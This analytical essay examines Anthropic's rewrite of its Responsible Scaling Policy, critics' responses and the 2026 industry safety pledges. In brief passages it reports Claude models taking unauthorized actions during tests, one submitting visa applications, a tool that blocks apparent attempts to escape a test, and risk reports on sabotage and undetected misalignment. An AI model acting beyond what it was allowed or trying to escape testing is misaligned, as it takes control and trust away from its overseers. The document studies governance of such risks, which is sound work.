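| Dimension | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Down |
| Obligation | Security against state-level thieves required at the highest AI research threshold | Recommended for the industry | Down |
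| Obligation | A rival's conduct could excuse weaker ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards stay, whatever rivals do | Up |
| Precision | Safety levels with required safeguards | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained | Down |
| Risks | Threshold at automating an entry-level researcher's work | Threshold at replacing all researchers or doubling the pace of AI progress | Down |
| Risks | Radiological and nuclear weapons have thresholds | Neither has one | Down |
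| Risks | No separate threshold for sabotage by AI | A threshold for AI systems in a position to commit it | Up |
| Release conditions | Full safeguards unless a rival lacks them | Delay only if Anthropic clearly leads or its rivals are safe | Down |
| Release conditions | No promise to match rivals | Effort to match better safeguards of similar cost | Up |
| Scrutiny | Summaries of tests and safeguards at release | Regular reports on overall risk, including some internal models | Up |
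| Scrutiny | Outside experts give advice | Full outside review in some cases | Up |
| Scrutiny | Anthropic tells the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | No such promise | Down |

Seven changes lower the policy's score, and most of these concern what Anthropic must do about more dangerous models in future. Five changes raise it, two of which concern what Anthropic must tell people. The lack of a promise to notify the government matters less than it would have in 2025, because California now requires some confidential reports.

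Outside review also adds less than it appears to. Unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic must commission one only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's public version leaves out important information. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows what readers get in place of the lost promise. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to detect is "very unlikely", but that if such misalignment exists, preventing a catastrophe is only "somewhat likely". Anthropic would probably not have published the second judgement if it wanted only to reassure people. Campos's complaint from 2023 still applies, though, because outsiders cannot tell what probability "somewhat likely" stands for or whether that probability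 is good enough.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave four main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

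The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but governments had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth, and the US federal government had made little progress on safety.

Anthropic also argued that one company alone may be unable to build the safeguards that later models need. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. The example fits imperfectly because RAND was describing its fifth and highest security level, whereas the measures that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations correspond roughly to the fourth.

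The last reason was competition. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". The old footnote also covered part of this situation, so Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and used the exception when necessary. Williams and Freund think this would have been worse, because it would have given the company a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

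The reasons support some of the changes better than others. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to rewrite thresholds, but not to abandon a promise to stop when a model has clearly crossed one. Anthropic had already dealt with ambiguity another way in 2025, by activating ASL-3 as a precaution. Of the four reasons, only competition directly supports dropping the promise to pause, and it depends on what rivals do rather than on new evidence about the danger.

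The timing of one change also weakens the case for it. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required subjective judgement. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it did not use the change to avoid writing one. Still, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a company removes a threshold just as its models approach it.

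### What Anthropic thinks its policy achieved

Anthropic judged its 2023 theory of change a partial success. The policy had pushed the company's staff to build the ASL-3 safeguards, other companies had adopted similar frameworks and in some cases similar classifiers, and lawmakers had begun to require frameworks. But the thresholds had not created much agreement about the risks, and governments had not stepped in.

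The successes are mostly in publication and in safeguards that Anthropic could manage, while the failures involve the outside help that would have made stopping tolerable for the company.

The verdict also raises a problem for the new policy. If staff built ASL-3 because they could not launch models without it, they will probably be less motivated by goals that Anthropic can miss without delaying anything. Anthropic started its planned security research projects by April. In October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a goal for finding ways around its own safeguards nearly three months early. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic chose the October goal and judged the result itself, and neither success required it to hold back a model.

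Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still believes in the race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If so, competition for staff puts some of the same pressure on companies that diplomatic praise and censure put on states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may name a practice just to show they would fit in. He also objects that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety.

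### How binding the pause was

The critics mostly accept that Anthropic should not have kept a promise it didn't intend to carry out, but they dispute whether Anthropic broke its word by withdrawing the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it did, because people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to trust the company, work for it or ask for stricter laws. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before a model made a decision unavoidable, but says its new promises are only statements of intent.

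Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause without regulation was "not a core goal" of such policies, and that the aim was to establish practices that could become a minimum for regulation if governments were willing, or the best available protection if they were not. He also thinks companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely in advance. This is broadly consistent with his position in 2023, when he already doubted that voluntary policies would be enough.

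Other people at Anthropic had given a stronger impression. In an online argument about the first version, Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them had not read the document. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic even if it later wanted to change course. After the rewrite, Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

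Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, offers the most useful testimony because it counts partly against his own side. He says that no version made clear what a "commitment" meant, but that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the promises sound more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement, including on his own part. He also says that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, after which Anthropic published two more versions containing the old pledge. The early discussion didn't mean that Anthropic had decided to drop the pledge, but outsiders had no way of knowing it was in doubt.

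The documents support a position between the two sides. Readers were right to take the pause seriously, because Version 2.2 used the words "commitment" and "will", and Anthropic had treated even small requirements as binding. In 2024, for example, it admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. But Version 2.2 also contained the footnote about rivals and allowed the board to change the policy. The pause was therefore a real promise that Anthropic could revoke, and Anthropic revoked it before having to keep it. This did not violate the policy's text, but it disappointed an expectation that Anthropic had helped to create and had benefited from.

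Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they value the new reports. They still think losing the commitment makes a dangerous release more likely. A pause would have drawn public attention to the danger in a way that a report admitting high risk will not. They also say Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Chris Painter of METR, who also likes the new reports, worries that without a clear threshold the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

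### A dispute over validity or application

In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the revision treats each rule differently. Anthropic still accepts the publication rule and publishes more than before. Its changes to the testing rule are disputes about application, because it still thinks thresholds matter and keeps trying to define them. It also accepts the safeguards rule for existing models.

Anthropic disputes the validity of the stopping rule. It no longer accepts that a good developer must stop, regardless of what others do, when it cannot control a model's risks. OpenAI's clause on rivals is milder because it creates an exception but leaves the duty in place. Anthropic has replaced the duty with one to stop when it is clearly ahead or when its rivals are careful too. In Granovetter's model, Anthropic was once willing to go first and now usually waits for others.

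A duty that mostly applies when others share it is a different rule from the one Anthropic announced in 2023. One could still argue that this is a dispute over application, because Anthropic wants the whole industry to keep risks low and its new policy requires an excuse for going ahead with a dangerous model. If the excuse rests largely on rivals' models, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to persuade governments to act. A company that felt no obligation would not need such a procedure.

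### What rivals did next

Williams and Freund predicted that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but hoped they would copy the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. The weaker pause pledges that the Future of Life Institute found at several companies in 2026 do not by themselves confirm the prediction. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tied their pledges to rivals' conduct in 2025, so Anthropic's rewrite cannot have caused those changes. If anything, Anthropic followed its rivals in making its promises conditional.

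Google DeepMind and xAI later made their frameworks stricter in places. Other companies could still imitate Anthropic's revision, and any that want to loosen their frameworks can cite Anthropic's argument as a respectable precedent.

Companies came to treat pausing as a joint decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to companies that continued. The same week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules.

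The companies soon acted more cautiously than they had promised. After Claude models took unauthorized actions during tests, Anthropic paused some training, as OpenAI did in August (Axios, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built a tool, comparable to OpenAI's 30-minute rule, that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and ends the task. These steps look more like responses to similar accidents than like one company copying the other's policy.

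The second prediction, that rivals would copy the new reports, has less support. OpenAI's misalignment disclosures are probably the closest equivalent from a rival, but they do not assess whether the overall risk is justified. METR's pilot study of internal AI agents is closer in content, but the companies did not write it.

In April Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7 percent. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much harm, and six weeks is short for an "extended" pause. In an essay, Amodei described the decision as proactive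 and not a response to an incident, but he still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

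## Deciding whether later pledges continue the norm or replace it

Anthropic and OpenAI had both weakened their promises to pause, yet in about ten weeks at the end of 2026 they signed three new joint pledges: the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, the Paris Call, and the Dumfries House Principles in Britain. A signature alone doesn't show whether a new pledge restates what companies have already promised, extends the norm to new duties or new companies, or replaces it with something easier.

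Suppose Northlight has promised not to release a model if its filters fail in testing. A year later it signs a pledge to have an outside auditor confirm that it tests its filters. The filters then fail, the auditor confirms that Northlight ran the tests properly, and Northlight releases the model anyway. It has kept the new pledge but broken the old one. If critics still object to the release, the new pledge has added to the norm. If they accept the auditor's report as good enough, it has replaced the norm's most demanding rule.

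### Comparing five pledges with Seoul

The first step is to compare the texts and check, for each of the five rules, whether the new pledge allows anything that the Seoul commitments rule out. The second is to compare the signatories, because a pledge signed only by existing adopters can deepen the norm but can't spread it. The third is to look for deadlines, outside checks and consequences for a company that breaks the pledge. A new pledge doesn't cancel an old one unless its text says so, so a missing rule suggests replacement but doesn't prove it.

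In the table, "weaker", "similar" and "stronger" are relative to the Seoul text. "None described" means that published accounts of the pledge mention no such promise.

| | White House, July 2023 | Chinese industry, December 2024 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Dumfries House, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Weaker: reports on models, no framework | Weaker: openness about models, no framework | Weaker: a roadmap for controls, added in December | None described | Weaker: "transparent by design" |
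| Testing | Weaker: no thresholds | Weaker: red-teaming without red lines | Mixed: firmer during training, no thresholds | Weaker: no common risk limits | None described |
| Safeguards | Weaker: mainly security | Different: data, infrastructure, open source | Mixed: must fix problems, no thresholds | None described | Weaker: "safe" by design |
| Stopping | None | None described | None | None described | None described |
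| Scrutiny | Similar: some outside testing | Weaker: openness to government and public | Stronger: auditor and board committee | Similar: outside testing "where appropriate" | None described |
| Signatories | 7 at first, all later at Seoul | 17, one already at Seoul | 6, all from Seoul | 10 companies, 6 countries | Several Seoul signatories |
| Deadlines | None | None described | Added in December | None | None described |
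| Consequences | None | None stated, but close ties to the state | None stated | None described | Unclear |

The Seoul commitments extended the White House commitments of July 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, seven developers promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect unreleased weights, and to report what their models could and could not do. They did not promise to set thresholds or to hold back a model that did badly, but all seven accepted both duties at Seoul ten months later. The older pledge stayed open, and Apple joined it in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), but has not signed the stricter Seoul text.

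The Chinese commitments of December 2024 did more to bring in new companies. Of the seventeen signatories, which included DeepSeek, only Zhipu had already signed the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical language in the Seoul and Chinese texts and thought the first had directly inspired the second. Both cover red-teaming, transparency and internal organization. The Chinese text goes further on data security and open-source models, but it does not focus on red lines that a model should not cross, which were central to the Seoul text. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

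The Chinese pledge may have more force than its wording suggests. The industry alliance behind it takes guidance from a government ministry, and an earlier voluntary pledge from the alliance helped lead to Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. But Singer also hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish frameworks. Two signed, but neither had published a framework by December 2025.

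### The Joint Commitment

President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September 2026. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
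2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This provides for much stronger scrutiny than the Seoul commitments because it calls for an outside auditor. It also covers internal audit, which is weak in most existing frameworks.

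The four points require companies to fix the problems they find, but not to delay a release until they have done so. They also set no thresholds, so the auditor checks whether a company's controls work but has no agreed level of risk to compare the results with. A developer could satisfy all four points and still release a model whose release paragraph IV of the Seoul text would have ruled out.

The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, so the Joint Commitment added no new companies. Microsoft and Amazon notably did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft later signed both the Paris Call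 and the Dumfries House Principles, so it evidently does not object to pledges in general. The critical holdouts (Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai) were not part of the agreement.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the pledge's main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and afterwards circulated a draft with help from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In life-cycle theory, Zuckerberg was a norm entrepreneur and the White House was his platform. Meta had refused to sign the European code a year earlier. Its leaders may have come to accept outside checks since then, or they may prefer their own text to a law.

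Some evidence supports the less generous reading. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the Joint Commitment a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Johnson said on the same occasion that earlier proposals from a House task force had been "rendered obsolete". So the Joint Commitment may be a substitute for a law more than for the Seoul commitments.

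Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The phrase is consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, since all norms bind people through shared moral judgement. But shared judgement binds companies only if somebody is ready to condemn a breach, and in the same remarks Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The auditors are supposed to examine the models, but Trump also said it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine models so complex.

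Reactions differed over whether the commitment was a first step or was enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated its goal as achieved. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation that left some questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

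The text had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the ones below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for the controls, and "aim" to convene the board committee |

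These deadlines are an improvement, given how much the Paris deadline helped to get frameworks published. But the board meeting is only an aim, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one, so Stan's word, "voluntary", fits better.

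Any pressure will probably come from the Super Intelligence Force, the government task force that agreed the dates with the companies. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing had prompted the task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Public rebukes from a body like this would count as socialization even without fines.

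### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is closer to a partial restatement of the Seoul commitments. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", wording almost as loose as Seoul's, and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, which could be useful. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with six countries. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not.

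The Dumfries House Principles are mostly about a different subject. King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted ten principles after two months of talks. LaCasse reports that they cover the environment, fairness and human dignity as well as safety, and that they require humans to always remain in control of AI systems. As a general principle, the control requirement is about as easy to sign as any promise in the table, but it could support a strict stopping rule if someone specified what a developer should do when it isn't sure of keeping control.

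### The calls to slow down

None of the four pledges that followed Seoul repeats its promise to stop. The idea came back in September 2026 by another route, when several company leaders called for slower or more closely supervised development. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, sets out the main proposals:

- Amodei wanted developers to pace their work at the frontier, with outside teams given "employee-like access" to verify that they kept their commitments.
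- Elon Musk wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release.
- Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the body through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself.
- OpenAI backed a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require outside evaluators inside frontier developers.

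Amodei calls for a joint slowdown, whereas the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February applied only to Anthropic. Stated like the other rules, the joint version would be roughly that a good developer slows down when its main rivals do too and outsiders can confirm it. A company can endorse this rule and keep racing because its rivals haven't slowed. The rule constrains developers only if they also accept a duty to help bring about those conditions.

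Some of them are doing so. Embedded evaluators would give each company evidence that the others had really slowed down, and without that evidence no company in Granovetter's model would slow down. A brokerage-style body could also punish its members, as the American brokerage body does with fines and bans. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Among other things, she wants companies to be obliged to fix the problems testers find, and a clear division of responsibility.

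Developments since September are less encouraging. The Joint Commitment came two weeks after these proposals, and Amodei and Musk were among those who signed it. It included the proposal for auditors but left out the slowdown. Around the same time, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), which removes one of the conditions for a joint pause. Anthropic acted alone when it postponed a training run in November. The September calls have revived the purpose of the stopping rule, but no signed text yet requires developers to stop jointly.

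### Taking hold or starting again

People who think the norm is taking hold can point out that companies and governments keep returning to it. The Joint Commitment calls for a hired auditor who reports to the board, while the 2023 White House pledge called only for some outside testing before release. The Trump administration dislikes regulation and had no obligation to uphold the Seoul summit's commitments, yet it asked for more outside scrutiny than Seoul did. A norm that lasts through such a change of government is probably not just a fashion.

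The opposing view is that each new pledge replaces the last. Companies get credit for signing, people stop paying attention to the text, and a new pledge arrives before anybody has checked the old one. Washington alone provides several examples from 2026. In June it created a voluntary review of new models before release, which gave the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading developers on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules. The Joint Commitment followed eight weeks later, and its auditors have no stated duty to check whether a company has kept its Seoul promises.

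The two views predict different things for 2027:

| What to watch | If the norm is taking hold | If each pledge resets the clock |
|---|---|---|
| January deadlines | Companies show that they met them, or explain why not | They pass with little comment |
| First audits | Companies publish the main findings and act on them | No reports, or only a statement that an audit took place |
| Microsoft and Amazon | They adopt similar controls without signing | They do nothing new, and nobody asks them to |
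| The next pledge | It refers to the 2026 promises and adds to them | It has a new name, new dates and no account of the old ones |
| A seriously bad audit result | The company delays the model, and rivals accept the same duty | The company promises improvements and releases on schedule |

Both views predict that most of the six will have hired an auditor by New Year, because hiring one is cheap and easy to announce. The audits themselves will be better evidence of whether later pledges continue the norm or replace it. On outside scrutiny, the view that they continue it has some support, because the Joint Commitment went further than Seoul, but the Paris Call six weeks later did not. On stopping, the record since Seoul fits the view that they replace it. A delayed release after a bad audit would be the clearest reason to reconsider that view.
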